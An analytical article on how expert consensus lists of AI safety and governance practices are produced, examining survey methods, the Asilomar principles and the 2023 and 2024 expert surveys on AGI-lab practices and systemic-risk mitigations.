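# Consensus lists of recommended AI safety and governance practices

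## What is a consensus list, and how is one made?

A consensus list is a published set of recommended practices, policies or research topics, presented as having the agreement of a group of experts. In AI safety and governance, these lists address the risks of advanced AI systems, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and people losing control of the systems. Research institutes, conference organisers, groups of scientists and charitable funders publish them. The intended readers are mostly people who must make decisions before the science is settled, such as managers at AI companies, officials who draft laws and technical standards, and foundation staff who fund research.

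An item on a list can be a practice for companies, a policy for governments, a topic for researchers or a goal for funders. The same subject can appear in all four forms. For example, a company can commission a third-party model audit, in which people outside the company examine an AI model it built. A legislature can require such audits, and researchers can study how to give auditors access without letting the model leak. A funder can aim for a world with enough competent auditors. That would be an intermediate goal, more specific than "reduce catastrophic risk from AI" but less specific than a single project or law.

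Agreement on one form doesn't imply agreement on the others. Someone who wants every AI company to hire auditors may still think it is too early to require this by law. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, calling their list of research topics "not a policy document".

What "consensus" means also depends on how the publishers made the list. They may ask experts to rate statements, circulate a draft for comment, collect signatures on a finished text, or let one funder or adviser choose the items. Many combine these methods.

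### Rating prepared statements

In a survey, the researchers write the items first. For example, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) took its items from what AI companies already did or planned to do, from the literature, and from talks with experts and colleagues. The researchers then choose whom to ask, send out the items and count the answers. Respondents can reject an item but can't reword it, and a practice the researchers forgot gets no score.

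Respondents usually answer on a Likert scale, a fixed range from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Researchers often turn the answers into numbers, say from -2 to 2, and average them for each item to get its mean agreement, written as M.

In an invented example, ten experts rate two items. Item A is "AI companies should publish a summary of their safety tests". Item B is "AI companies should not release a model until a government agency has approved it".

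| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree (2) | 0 | 7 |
| Somewhat agree (1) | 10 | 0 |
| Neither (0) | 0 | 1 |
| Somewhat disagree (-1) | 0 | 0 |
| Strongly disagree (-2) | 0 | 2 |
| Mean agreement (M) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Median (middle answer) | 1 | 2 |
| Share who agree | 100% | 70% |

M alone does not distinguish these items. Everyone mildly favors A, while most of the group strongly favors B and a fifth rejects it outright.

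Taking the median instead of the average doesn't help. In the example, the median puts B above A and hides the two objectors completely. Medians do have a sound rationale, since an average treats the step from "neither" to "somewhat agree" as equal to the step from "somewhat" to "strongly", and it may not be. *Guidelines for Management of Urgent Symptoms in Patients with Cholangiocarcinoma*, a set of medical recommendations, used medians for this reason. The better remedy is to print all the answers, as *From Catering to Clinical Care*, an expert survey about meals in psychiatric hospitals, did next to its means.

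Someone has to set a pass mark to turn scores into "consensus". Medicine has a large literature on how researchers do this, and the pass marks vary widely. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* covers 287 studies, of which 81% defined consensus as a percentage of agreement. The pass mark was 70% in 87 studies, 75% in 49 and 80% in 67. Item B would narrowly pass at 70% and fail at 75%. *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences* cites a review in which the pass marks ranged from 20% to 100%.

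Some panels add a second test to catch items that divide participants. *Vietnamese Consensus on the Structure and Content of Asthma Action Plan* required more than 80% of participants to agree with an item and fewer than 10% to disagree strongly, so B fails both tests.

"Consensus" can mean that experts agree with a statement or that they agree with each other, as *Use of Delphi in health sciences research* explains. Ten experts who all reject a statement have reached consensus only in the second sense. By the paper's count, roughly 26% of Delphi studies never define the word.

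### Who gets asked

Most surveys on AI governance practices use a purposive sample, in which researchers choose respondents for their expertise rather than at random. This is hard to avoid in a small field with no register of members. However, the resulting percentages describe only the people who answered and can't be statistically generalized to all experts.

The alternative is to select respondents by a rule. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) did this in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, an early survey of technical experts' views on governance. In September and October 2019 they wrote to 3,030 researchers with papers accepted at two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey. Among respondents, 68% wanted the field to give AI safety more priority. The figure was 47% in a 2016 survey, but the definition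 of AI safety changed in between, so some of the rise may come from the wording. The 2019 survey also found that 59% agreed that research institutions should practise pre-publication review, meaning serious discussion of the ethical implications before a paper comes out.

In that survey, researchers who knew more about AI safety, or gave it higher priority, were more likely to support pre-publication review. So for any list made by rating, a hand-picked panel of safety specialists would probably score practices higher than the field at large would, even if both were asked the same questions.

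When groups answer differently, a survey's average also depends on how many people from each group reply. Zhang and colleagues asked how important it was for companies and governments to manage the risks of US-China competition over AI, on a scale from 0 to 3. The mean was 1.77, but respondents who had been undergraduates in China averaged 2.26 and those from European universities averaged 1.59.

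### Asking more than once

A Delphi study is a survey in several rounds. Experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and may then revise their own. *Global expert consensus on the importance of secondary stroke prevention* describes a typical example. Two chairs wrote 11 statements, each with supporting evidence. In the first round, the organisers asked anyone who disagreed to explain why, and invited everyone to suggest better wording. Statements that fell short of 75% agreement were revised and sent out again in a second round, which was followed by a final meeting.

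Suppose the organisers of the invented survey did this with item B. The two objectors explain that an agency might sit on an application for years. The organisers add a 60-day limit, both objectors now agree, and agreement rises to 90%. This is an improvement, and it also puts the objectors' reasons on record, which a single round of tick-boxes would not have done. But the panel has agreed to a weaker item than the original, and a reader who sees only the final percentage can't tell how much of the increase came from persuasion and how much from the rewrite.

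A variant called the Policy Delphi is meant to map disagreement instead of reducing it. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, ran one on European AI governance in mid-2024, with 29 respondents over two rounds. They graded consensus as high, medium or low at 80%, 70% and 60%. For some policies, they asked separately how desirable and how probable each one was, a distinction that an ordinary agreement scale would have missed. Respondents liked the idea of more citizen participation but doubted that it would happen.

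Ojanen and colleagues applied the Delphi method loosely, though. Only 12 people answered both rounds, and they were given general findings rather than the full first-round results, so the panel had little chance to converge. Two respondents in the first round and one in the second came from industry.

### Drafting, signing and selecting

For other lists, a committee drafts a prose text from proposals in the literature, sends it to invited participants, and revises it based on their comments, repeating the last two steps until the objections are few or mild enough for it to publish. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) describe this kind of process in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

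The committee chooses the starting items and usually has a large say in who is invited, so an "expert" is in effect anyone who was invited. Participants have more power over the wording than survey respondents do, because they can object and get a sentence softened or a topic added. "Consensus" then means that nobody objected strongly enough to hold up the text. Unless the committee publishes the comments, readers can't tell who objected to what, or how many people did.

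When a list is made by collecting signatures, participants may have no say over the wording. A small group finishes a text and asks others to add their names, either as invited co-authors, who may still get to edit it, or through an open web form, which doesn't allow edits. The drafters choose every item, and the experts are whoever agrees to sign, perhaps with the better-known names at the top. Someone who accepts nine recommendations and rejects the tenth must sign for all ten or not sign at all. Not signing is the only way to dissent, and it is almost impossible to interpret, because a missing name may belong to an opponent, to someone whose employer objects, or to someone who never saw the email. A signature count also has no denominator, because nobody knows how many people read an open letter without signing it, whereas a survey can report how many people declined to answer.

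Finally, a single funder or adviser may choose the items through an informal process of reading, talking to people, settling on criteria and listing what meets them. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, by the charity evaluator GiveWell, is based on several years of informal discussions and a good deal of reading, and reports the main factors its writers considered. The funder or adviser decides which experts to consult and whether to mention their disagreements. The resulting list is one person's or one office's judgement, and is a consensus only in a loose sense.

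Funders have to judge within a budget, a constraint the other methods often lack. A funder who backs one goal has less money for the next, whereas a survey respondent can strongly agree with fifty items without having to choose between them. A funder also has good reason to leave out a goal when it is unclear whether achieving it would do good or harm (the problem of sign uncertainty).

### An early example: the Asilomar AI Principles

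In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, brought AI researchers, company leaders and others to the Asilomar conference grounds in California. The list that came out of the meeting was drafted, then rated, then signed.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers of the Asilomar conference read existing reports on AI and compiled a long list of views on how to manage it. They merged the overlapping views into draft principles, surveyed the attendees before the conference, and revised the draft heavily. At the conference, small groups discussed the principles and proposed new ones, better wordings and, in several cases, competing versions of a single principle. The organisers then surveyed all the attendees on every version and kept the 23 principles that at least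 90% of them supported.

Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended, told the Future of Life Institute that the exercise was "something like a meta-analysis" of earlier sets of principles, and that it would take work to clarify them.

Under a 90% rule, eleven opponents in a room of 100 can block any principle. When people vote on rival versions of a principle, the version that offends the fewest is the most likely to pass, and the published text reflects this. One of the items in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) is that teams developing AI "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards", but it doesn't specify which standards or what cooperation would involve. Another, "Capability Caution", opens with "There being no consensus" and recommends against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Attendees who disagreed about those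 limits could agree on this principle because it doesn't take a side.

Some participants thought this looseness was right for the time. The physicist Anthony Aguirre told Gizmodo he hoped people would interpret the principle that research should create "beneficial intelligence" in many ways. Lin was less comfortable, recalling a lot of talk at the conference about aligning AI with human values and little about what those values are. Lin's remark seems more telling, since a principle open to many readings will also get votes from people who would argue over any particular one.

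The published list gives the 23 principles without their vote shares, so readers can't tell a unanimous principle from one that met the threshold for inclusion by a single vote. It also omits the principles that failed, which would have best shown where the attendees disagreed.

After the conference the Institute opened the principles for signature, and 5,720 people have signed. Most of them had no part in the wording. The total also counts every signature equally, however strongly the signer supported the principles. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed, and endorsed the Capability Caution principle because, as a scientist, he dislikes unjustified assumptions. But he then told the Future of Life Institute that "this principle bothers me", because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was close, and he thought job losses and terrorism were more pressing.

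Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, object to how participants were chosen. The conference was by invitation only, and in their view it let the people who build and profit from AI set the terms of public debate, leaving the public to react. Readers can accept this objection to the invitations even if they doubt the paper's account of the organisers' motives. A higher approval threshold would not have answered it, because the organisers had already decided who could vote.

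## What did experts in 2023 say AGI labs should do?

In May 2023, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published a survey by Schuett and colleagues on practices for AGI labs. Unlike the Asilomar organisers, who published the principles that passed but not the vote shares, Schuett and colleagues reported how many people gave each answer to each of the 50 items. Readers can therefore redo most of the arithmetic behind the survey's best-known result, that 98% of the experts agreed with several of the practices.

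An AGI lab here is a company whose stated goal is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The researchers named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and also counted Microsoft and Meta because they do similar research. In the researchers' simple model of how rules for such companies develop, companies try out different practices, some become accepted as best practice, standards bodies write those into standards, and legislators turn the standards into law. The researchers hoped the survey would help people settle what counts as best practice.

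### How the researchers ran the survey

Labs already followed some of the listed practices, such as assessing a model's risks before release, and had said they would follow others, such as hiring outside auditors. The rest came from the literature and from conversations with experts and colleagues.

To pick the experts, the researchers first chose sectors: AGI labs, academia, civil society (non-profits and think tanks), and a mixed group of government bodies, consulting firms and other technology companies. They then chose organisations within each sector and people within each organisation, and finally added individuals who belonged to none of those organisations. They judged expertise by criteria such as publications and job roles, but also considered who was available and willing to take part. The final list had 92 names.

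The survey ran from 26 April to 8 May 2023, and 51 of the 92 replied. Schuett and colleagues note that this 55.4% response rate is high compared with earlier surveys of AI researchers. Respondents had to answer 30 of the items and could skip the other 20. They rated each item on the same scale from -2 to 2 as in the invented example earlier, or chose "I don't know". The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or about 13 seconds an item for someone who answered all 50. At that pace, respondents could judge whether a practice sounded right but could hardly think through its drawbacks.

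On 5 May, while the survey was still open, the researchers invited the same 92 people to a one-hour online workshop on how to create and implement best practices. They reminded the 21 who attended to fill in the survey. Some respondents may have answered after hearing the researchers and their peers discuss the subject, so the answers may not have been fully independent. However, an hour's discussion is unlikely to have produced as much agreement as the survey found. Schuett and colleagues posted the paper on 11 May, three days after the survey closed.

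### What the respondents answered

On average, 85.2% of respondents somewhat or strongly agreed with an item and 4.6% disagreed. The mean agreement score across all 50 items was 1.39, a bit less than halfway between "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree". A majority agreed with 49 of the items, and a majority strongly agreed with 28.

The table gives the counts for the seven items with 98% agreement and the five items with the lowest means. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do things that could cause severe harm, such as assist a cyberattack. Red teaming means having people attack a model, or try to make it misbehave, to find its weaknesses.

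| Item | Agree | Neither | Disagree | Don't know | Answers | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment risk assessment | 50 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 51 | 1.90 |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | 50 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 51 | 1.88 |
| Third-party model audits | 50 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 51 | 1.80 |
| Safety restrictions on model use | 50 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 51 | 1.80 |
| Red teaming by outsiders | 50 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 51 | 1.76 |
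| Monitoring systems and their uses | 50 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 51 | 1.75 |
| Internal review before publishing research | 50 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 51 | 1.69 |
| Notify a state actor before deployment | 37 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 51 | 0.90 |
| Notify affected parties | 20 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 36 | 0.89 |
| Inter-lab scrutiny | 23 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 39 | 0.72 |
| Avoid capability jumps | 21 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 37 | 0.64 |
| Notify other labs | 16 | 11 | 5 | 6 | 38 | 0.44 |

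The researchers set no formal threshold for consensus. Of the 50 items, 45 would pass at 70% agreement, 44 at 75% and 38 at 80%, which are common thresholds in medicine. At the 90% threshold the Asilomar organisers used, 20 would pass.

Even the lowest-ranked item, notifying other labs before a release, had three times as many supporters as opponents. It fell short of a majority because 17 of the 38 people who answered had no view either way. Four of the five lowest items involve telling outsiders about a model, or letting them examine it, before release. Third-party audits also let outsiders examine a model before release, yet 50 of 51 people supported them. One difference is that a lab that commissions an audit chooses the auditor, whereas the low-scoring items involve rivals, governments or people the model might harm.

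Of 51 respondents, 49 agreed that labs should "report accidents and near misses to appropriate state actors and other AGI ...". Respondents were much less sure that labs should give advance notice of new models. Commercial secrecy is an obvious explanation, and competition law is another, since workshop participants raised antitrust concerns about practices that require labs to cooperate. But nobody asked the respondents for their reasons. Schuett and colleagues suggest that some may have thought advance notice unfeasible. They also mention that OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude came out on the same day, which they doubt was a coincidence.

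Some items higher up the list also met opposition that isn't visible in their averages, as with item B in that example. One item was that labs should not open-source powerful models (release them for anyone to download and run) unless they can show that doing so is safe enough. Its mean was 1.25, slightly above the 1.18 for an item about avoiding hype, although seven people disagreed with it and one disagreed with the hype item. It ranked higher because 29 people strongly agreed with it, compared with 17 for the hype item. Seven people also disagreed with the item that labs should treat major updates to a model like new models, and no item had more than seven opponents. "Avoid capability jumps" had the highest *percentage* of disagreement, 16.2%, but that was six people out of 37.

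Thirteen of 51 respondents (25.5%) answered "I don't know" when asked about enterprise risk management, a company-wide system for identifying and handling risks. The rate was 22.2% for notifying affected parties, 17.9% for inter-lab scrutiny, 15.8% for notifying other labs and 13.7% for complying with information security standards. The items on risk management and security standards both named technical frameworks as examples, and the researchers suspect that many respondents hadn't heard of the risk management ones. They concede that they should have described the concept more accessibly. Understanding the item on notifying affected parties requires no such background, so respondents may instead have been unsure who those parties would be or how a lab could find them.

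Answers that gave no opinion count toward the percentages but not the means. Enterprise risk management therefore has a respectable mean of 1.0 among the 38 people with an opinion, although only 57% of everyone who answered the item agreed with it.

### What does 98% mean?

Each of the seven 98% figures means that 50 out of 51 people agreed. Risk assessment and safety restrictions each had one person who neither agreed nor disagreed, and dangerous capability evaluations had one who didn't know. One person somewhat disagreed with audits and one with monitoring, while red teaming and internal review each had one who strongly disagreed.

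With 51 respondents, each person accounts for about two percentage points, so a single answer separates items at 98% agreement from those at 96%, such as having an emergency response plan. The short list in the paper's abstract also depends on small differences. It includes five practices with 98% agreement but leaves out monitoring and internal review, which have the same percentage and slightly lower means. Red teaming came fifth with a mean of 1.76, and monitoring came sixth with 1.75. If one person had moved from "somewhat" to "strongly" on monitoring, the two would have tied.

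Forty-one people received an invitation and didn't reply. If all of them disagreed with third-party audits, support among the people invited would be 50 out of 92, or 54%. If half of them agreed, it would be about 77%, and if all of them did, 99%. The survey data aren't enough to determine where in this range actual support falls.

The lowest figure is very unlikely. People ignore surveys because they are busy, and the researchers sent extra emails in the last three days partly because spam filters might have caught the earlier ones. But someone who thinks talk of AGI is a distraction would have had less reason than most to respond to 50 statements about AGI labs. Support among the 92 was probably somewhat below 98% but still very high.

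Sixteen items would have majority support even if everyone who didn't respond had disagreed. This result is useful because it doesn't depend on guesses about what nonrespondents think. The sixteen include the seven items with 98% agreement, along with pausing development when dangerous capabilities turn up, assessing risks before training, and releasing models in stages.

None of the optional items pass, because too few people answered them. Between 36 and 39 respondents rated each one. For example, 38 out of 39 people thought that labs should have a plan for responding to security incidents, which is 97.4%. But those 38 are only 41% of the people invited. The percentages for required and optional items look alike in the paper's charts, and a reader who wants to compare them has to check the number of answers. Four of the five lowest-rated items were optional too, so the evidence that experts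 are lukewarm about them is thinner than the evidence that they like audits. (The paper's appendix marks only 19 items as optional. The answer counts show that the twentieth was having a chief risk officer, which 38 people rated.)

### Who the respondents were

The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, released two evaluations of the survey in May 2025. According to Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, both evaluators rated the paper highly and thought it valuable for policy. The second evaluation involved a minor conflict of interest. Both evaluators also had criticisms. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) lists the over-representation of safety-minded people in the sample among the paper's main limitations.

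The evaluator was especially concerned that over 40% of the respondents worked at AGI labs. The true share is 49%, or 25 of the 51 respondents. The paper gives 43.9% because it counts the share of the 57 answers to the question about sectors, where people could tick more than one. Nobody ticked "government", although several items were about what labs should tell the state.

Thirty-three respondents let the researchers publish their names. Twelve of them listed an AGI lab as their affiliation: 11 Google DeepMind and one Anthropic. The remaining lab staff are anonymous, so readers can't tell how many, if any, came from OpenAI, Microsoft or Meta. One named respondent, Robert Trager, listed the Centre for the Governance of AI, which ran the survey.

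The most popular items would have stayed at the top even if the survey had excluded lab staff. The mean score for third-party audits was 1.80 among lab staff and 1.82 among academics and civil society. For dangerous capability evaluations, the means were 1.92 and 1.91.

More importantly, the academics and civil society staff were also chosen for their work on AGI safety and governance. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their list of experts probably favoured people they knew, and they recommend that future surveys include people from safety engineering, aviation, nuclear power and other fields. They defend the choice by arguing that the field is small and the 92 made up a large part of its leading experts.

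A rough comparison shows how much the choice of experts could matter. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, 59% of machine-learning researchers agreed that research institutions should practise pre-publication review. In the 2023 survey, 98% of respondents agreed that AGI labs should review their research internally for potential harms before publishing it. The surveys were worded differently and took place four years apart, and it's easier to ask this of a few large companies than of every university. But wording alone is unlikely to explain a 39-point gap, and some of it probably arose because the 2023 survey asked safety specialists.

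The second evaluator was more worried about where the items came from. If researchers collect practices that labs already follow, lab staff are likely to approve of them. The results partly fit this worry, since the three items with the highest means (risk assessment, dangerous capability evaluations and third-party audits) are the paper's own examples of things labs already did or planned to do. But people outside the labs rated these items just as highly, so lab staff favoring their own practices can't fully explain the ratings. The selection method more likely affected what the list contains, because a practice that no lab had tried, and that nobody had proposed in the literature the researchers read, had little chance of becoming an item. Reinstein and Pacchiardi (2025), in *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"*, pass on the suggestion that the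 researchers should have stated a rule for which practices to include.

### How much did the items commit anyone to?

The item with the highest mean said that labs should take "extensive measures" to find and assess the risks of a powerful model before releasing it. It is hard to imagine an expert on AI risk disagreeing, because "extensive" can mean very different things. A manager who has two weeks of in-house testing in mind could strongly agree, and so could a campaigner who wants a year of outside inspection with the power to block a release. The survey would count both as supporting the same practice, even though they disagree about nearly everything a regulator would have to decide.

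Many other items use a word that, like "extensive", leaves the standard undefined. For example, labs should establish "appropriate safety restrictions" on powerful models and have "a significant fraction of employees" work on safety. Another item reads: "AGI labs should pause the development process if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected." Almost everyone can accept this because each reader can interpret "sufficiently dangerous" differently. The item also doesn't specify who decides or how long the pause lasts.

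Schuett and colleagues write that the abstract wording of the survey items probably raised agreement. The items also didn't specify a time, so some respondents may have been thinking of the next year or two and others of the period just before AGI. They still regard the high agreement as "a feature, not a bug", because they think a survey can identify practices with broad support and other people can then work out the details.

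This is a good defence of using the survey to decide what to work on next. If 50 out of 51 specialists like the idea of third-party audits, it makes sense to spend money on finding out how to do them well. But the survey is weaker evidence of what experts would support in practice, because they would probably disagree about the details. The first Unjournal evaluator asked whether respondents would still support red teaming or audits "if they significantly delayed product releases". None of the 50 items mentioned a drawback of this kind.

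The workshop participants pointed out that there were no agreed criteria for judging an audit or a dangerous capability evaluation. They thought labs might give up profit for safety only if their competitors did the same, and that labs might feel pressure to race ahead of a less responsible company. They also worried that if a lab wrote down the risks it had found, someone could use the document against it in court. These concerns are compatible with the survey results, since people from the same pool of 92 could endorse a practice and still see serious obstacles to it, but only the endorsements were reported as percentages.

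Abstract wording doesn't fully explain which items people agreed with. "AGI labs should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models" is fairly concrete, since whether a lab has hired an outside team is a yes-or-no question, and 50 out of 51 people agreed. Another item asked for information security "eventually matching or exceeding that of intelligence agencies", which would be enormously expensive, and 88% agreed. Some of the least popular items are also among the plainest, such as "AGI labs should notify other labs before deploying powerful models" and the item that labs "should not deploy models that are much more capable than any existing models".

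The ranking partly reflects how easily respondents could interpret each item to suit their own views. The scores for red teaming and audits are therefore stronger evidence of firm support than the score for "appropriate" restrictions, even though the scores are almost the same.

Small differences in wording may also have shifted some scores. Most items say that labs "should" do something, but the item about offering powerful models only through an API (an online interface that lets people use a model without having a copy of it) says that labs "should strongly consider" it. The researchers think agreement with this item, at 76.5%, might have been even lower with the usual wording. All 50 items also recommend more caution or more openness. A respondent who tends to agree with any statement would therefore have looked like a keen supporter of safety, and the survey had no items recommending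 the opposite to detect this.

Later surveys were more specific. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports how effective and feasible experts thought 27 measures were. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts about the thresholds at which extra precautions should begin.

### Did lab staff agree more than everyone else?

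Schuett and colleagues report that lab staff agreed with the practices more than civil society or academics did. The mean across all items was 1.54 for lab staff, 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics, and they describe the lab staff's lead over both groups as statistically significant. In *New Survey*, a blog post from June 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues conclude that the experts closest to the technology seem to agree most. This would be important because the people who would have to follow the practices would be the ones most in favour of them.

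The paper's own figures don't support the claim that lab staff gave the highest scores. Averaging each group's published item means over all 50 items gives 1.45 for academics, 1.42 for lab staff and 1.34 for civil society. The academics' lead is larger on the 30 items that everyone had to answer, where they average 1.61, against 1.45 for civil society and 1.42 for lab staff. Lab staff come first only on the 20 optional items, each of which was scored by at most 14 academics and civil society staff combined.

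The paper also reports a test statistic that is too large for the groups it describes. The researchers compared ratings from lab staff and civil society using the Mann-Whitney U test, which pairs every rating from one group with every rating from the other and counts how often the first is higher, with ties counting as half. U therefore can't be larger than the number of pairs. Twenty-five lab staff rating 50 items could give at most 1,250 ratings, and 13 people from civil society could give at most 650, which makes at most 812,500 pairs. The paper reports a U of 1,106,715. Either the calculation contains an error or the groups in the test weren't the ones the paper describes.

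Even a correct version of the test would exaggerate the certainty of the result, because it treats one person's 50 answers as if they came from 50 people. Outsiders can't rerun it because the researchers withheld the data on where respondents worked. They had good reason to, since individuals would be easy to identify in such a small field, but the claim that lab staff agreed more is best set aside. The figures suggest that lab staff supported the practices about as much as the other respondents did.

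On individual items, the researchers found no significant differences between sectors, and none between men and women either. With groups this small, only a very large difference would have shown up. Some of the gaps are interesting as hints:

| Item | Lab staff | Academics | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause training of dangerous models | 1.36 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Register large training runs with a state actor | 0.87 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
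| Notify a state actor before deployment | 0.55 | 1.45 | 1.00 |
| Give independent researchers access to models | 1.38 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Let other labs' researchers scrutinise models | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Lab staff were less supportive than other respondents of stopping work and reporting to governments, but more supportive of scrutiny by researchers, including those at rival labs. They may trust fellow researchers more than officials. Academics and civil society staff may also have suspected that labs would go easy on each other. But the result on scrutiny by other labs comes from only 18 lab staff and 12 other people, so a few different answers could have changed it substantially.

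### What the researchers concluded, and what was missing

Schuett and colleagues urged labs to compare their own practices with the list and look for gaps, and suggested that regulators use it to decide which requirements to put into law. They also concluded that labs needed to improve their risk management, and recommended a board risk committee, a chief risk officer and an internal audit team that reports directly to the board.

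One of the Unjournal evaluators objected that this conclusion doesn't follow from the survey, even if it is true. That seems right. The survey shows that respondents wanted these arrangements. For example, 81% of the 37 people who answered the item on board risk committees agreed with it. But nobody asked respondents whether labs already had them, though half worked at labs and might have known. The researchers relied on public information instead, and found no sign that labs had any of the three. That was reasonable, but a lack of public statements is weak evidence about how a private company is organised. The second evaluator also wanted the paper to say more clearly that agreement with a practice "could indicate a host of different things".

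The researchers did not present the list as complete. They asked respondents what was missing and counted 50 further practices among the suggestions, though two of these overlap, since both are about building realistic models of how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Only two ideas came from more than one person: an internal review board and a "merge-and-assist clause", in which a lab promises to stop competing with another project and help it instead if that project is close to building AGI safely. Several people also mentioned balancing profit against the benefit to society.

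Because the other respondents never rated these suggestions, their popularity is unknown. Some seem like surprising omissions from the original 50. They include protecting whistleblowers, testing models during training as well as afterward, and tracking how far a lab's models can automate AI research. Others would have been more divisive, such as a cap on model size or measures to limit harm to AI systems that might be sentient.

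Some respondents wanted to give outsiders a say. They proposed citizens' assemblies on how much risk is acceptable, ways for affected communities to give feedback, and reports to an international organisation committed to human rights. Under the original items, labs would inform the public but not involve it in decisions.

Neither the original items nor the suggestions directly addressed whether companies should try to build AGI at all. The closest suggestion was that labs should keep a workable way to switch to narrower systems in case AGI can't be built safely.

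## Does the agreement hold when experts must judge effectiveness or choose?

People who took the 2023 survey could endorse all 50 practices without considering whether each would work or which they would give up first. In later surveys, researchers asked experts how well particular measures would reduce particular harms, made them choose a limited number, and asked about details such as who sets a safety limit. Support for outside audits and incident reports remained strong, but on many other topics experts agreed less as the questions became more specific.

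### Rating measures against particular harms

In August 2024, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute and colleagues ran the survey reported in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. They hoped to influence how the European Union applied its AI Act, a 2024 law that puts extra duties on companies with the largest general-purpose models. Officials had until May 2025 to produce a code of practice explaining how companies could comply.

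The researchers collected measures from academic papers, company documents and government guidance. They looked for measures that could plausibly reduce risk, and for practices that some companies had tried but others hadn't. At a conference in California in June 2024, 15 attendees rated an early list of 37 measures, which the researchers then refined to 27. The researchers credit the 2023 survey as a source for 15 of the 27, so the two surveys could be expected to cover similar ground. The second group of experts could still have given the measures low ratings.

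Uuk and colleagues contacted 303 experts, of whom 76 (25%) finished the survey and another 29 started but did not finish it. Of the 76, 29 specialised in AI safety and the rest in AI's effects on a particular area: 14 in discrimination and bias, 13 in democratic processes, 12 in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks and eight in critical infrastructure. Only six worked in industry, whereas about half of the 2023 respondents worked at AGI labs. This makes it harder to dismiss the results as companies endorsing their own practices, but few respondents had probably tried to carry out these measures inside a company.

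Respondents rated how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four kinds of risk. They were told to assume that the law required the measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator was watching. These generous assumptions set aside most of the worries that participants in the 2023 workshop raised, such as the lack of agreed criteria for judging an audit. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that the survey may therefore overestimate how well some measures would work in practice. They also warn that a high score isn't an endorsement, because an expert can think a measure would work and still oppose it as too costly.

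The table shows the percentage of the 76 experts who somewhat or strongly agreed that each measure would be effective against each risk. The last column shows the percentage who chose the measure as one of the ten that would work best in combination. The first eight rows are the measures the researchers recommended as priorities.

| Measure | Critical sectors | Democracy | CBRN | Bias | In top ten |
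|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits before release | 79 | 62 | 87 | 79 | 64 |
| Incident reports and sharing of security information | 91 | 72 | 91 | 70 | 55 |
| Whistleblower protections | 72 | 66 | 75 | 70 | 54 |
| Risk assessments before release | 82 | 70 | 86 | 78 | 53 |
| Risk committees, risk officers and internal audit | 74 | 59 | 79 | 63 | 49 |
| Thresholds for intolerable risk | 72 | 51 | 78 | 54 | 45 |
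| Outside assessment of a company's testing | 79 | 63 | 83 | 74 | 45 |
| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 68 | 51 | 84 | 66 | 42 |
| Prohibiting high-stakes uses | 61 | 46 | 55 | 41 | 46 |
| Restricting risky capabilities | 72 | 49 | 75 | 33 | 41 |
| Advanced model access for vetted researchers | 75 | 66 | 82 | 80 | 39 |
| Registering large training runs | 42 | 32 | 46 | 34 | 18 |
| Harmlessness training | 37 | 37 | 46 | 51 | 17 |
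| Unlearning | 37 | 16 | 50 | 26 | 9 |

Incident reports, third-party audits and risk assessments had the highest average ratings across the four risks, and each appeared on more than half of the top-ten lists. All three had also done very well in 2023. But several experts said that the value of a risk assessment depends on the independence of whoever carries it out, since a company that wants to release a model has a reason to find it safe. They also pointed to the lack of standard methods for audits and the need for independent auditors. One expert worried that incident reports could overwhelm the people who receive them.

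The ratings depended heavily on the harm. They varied most for restricting risky capabilities, such as a model's ability to browse the web or pursue long tasks by itself. Three quarters of the experts thought this would help against CBRN risks, and a third thought it would help against bias. The gap makes sense because a model can treat job applicants unfairly without browsing the web. Advanced information security had a similar gap, with 66% thinking it effective against CBRN risks and 36% against bias. Asking whether labs "should" have good security doesn't reveal this difference, because an expert on discrimination and an expert on bioweapons could both say yes while expecting very different benefits.

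In 2023, lab staff, academics and civil society all supported, on average, registering large training runs with a government. In 2024, fewer than half of the experts thought registration would effectively reduce any of the four risks. These answers are compatible because the 2024 respondents were rating each measure's own effect. A government can learn through registration that a powerful model is coming, but someone must still act on that information to reduce the risk.

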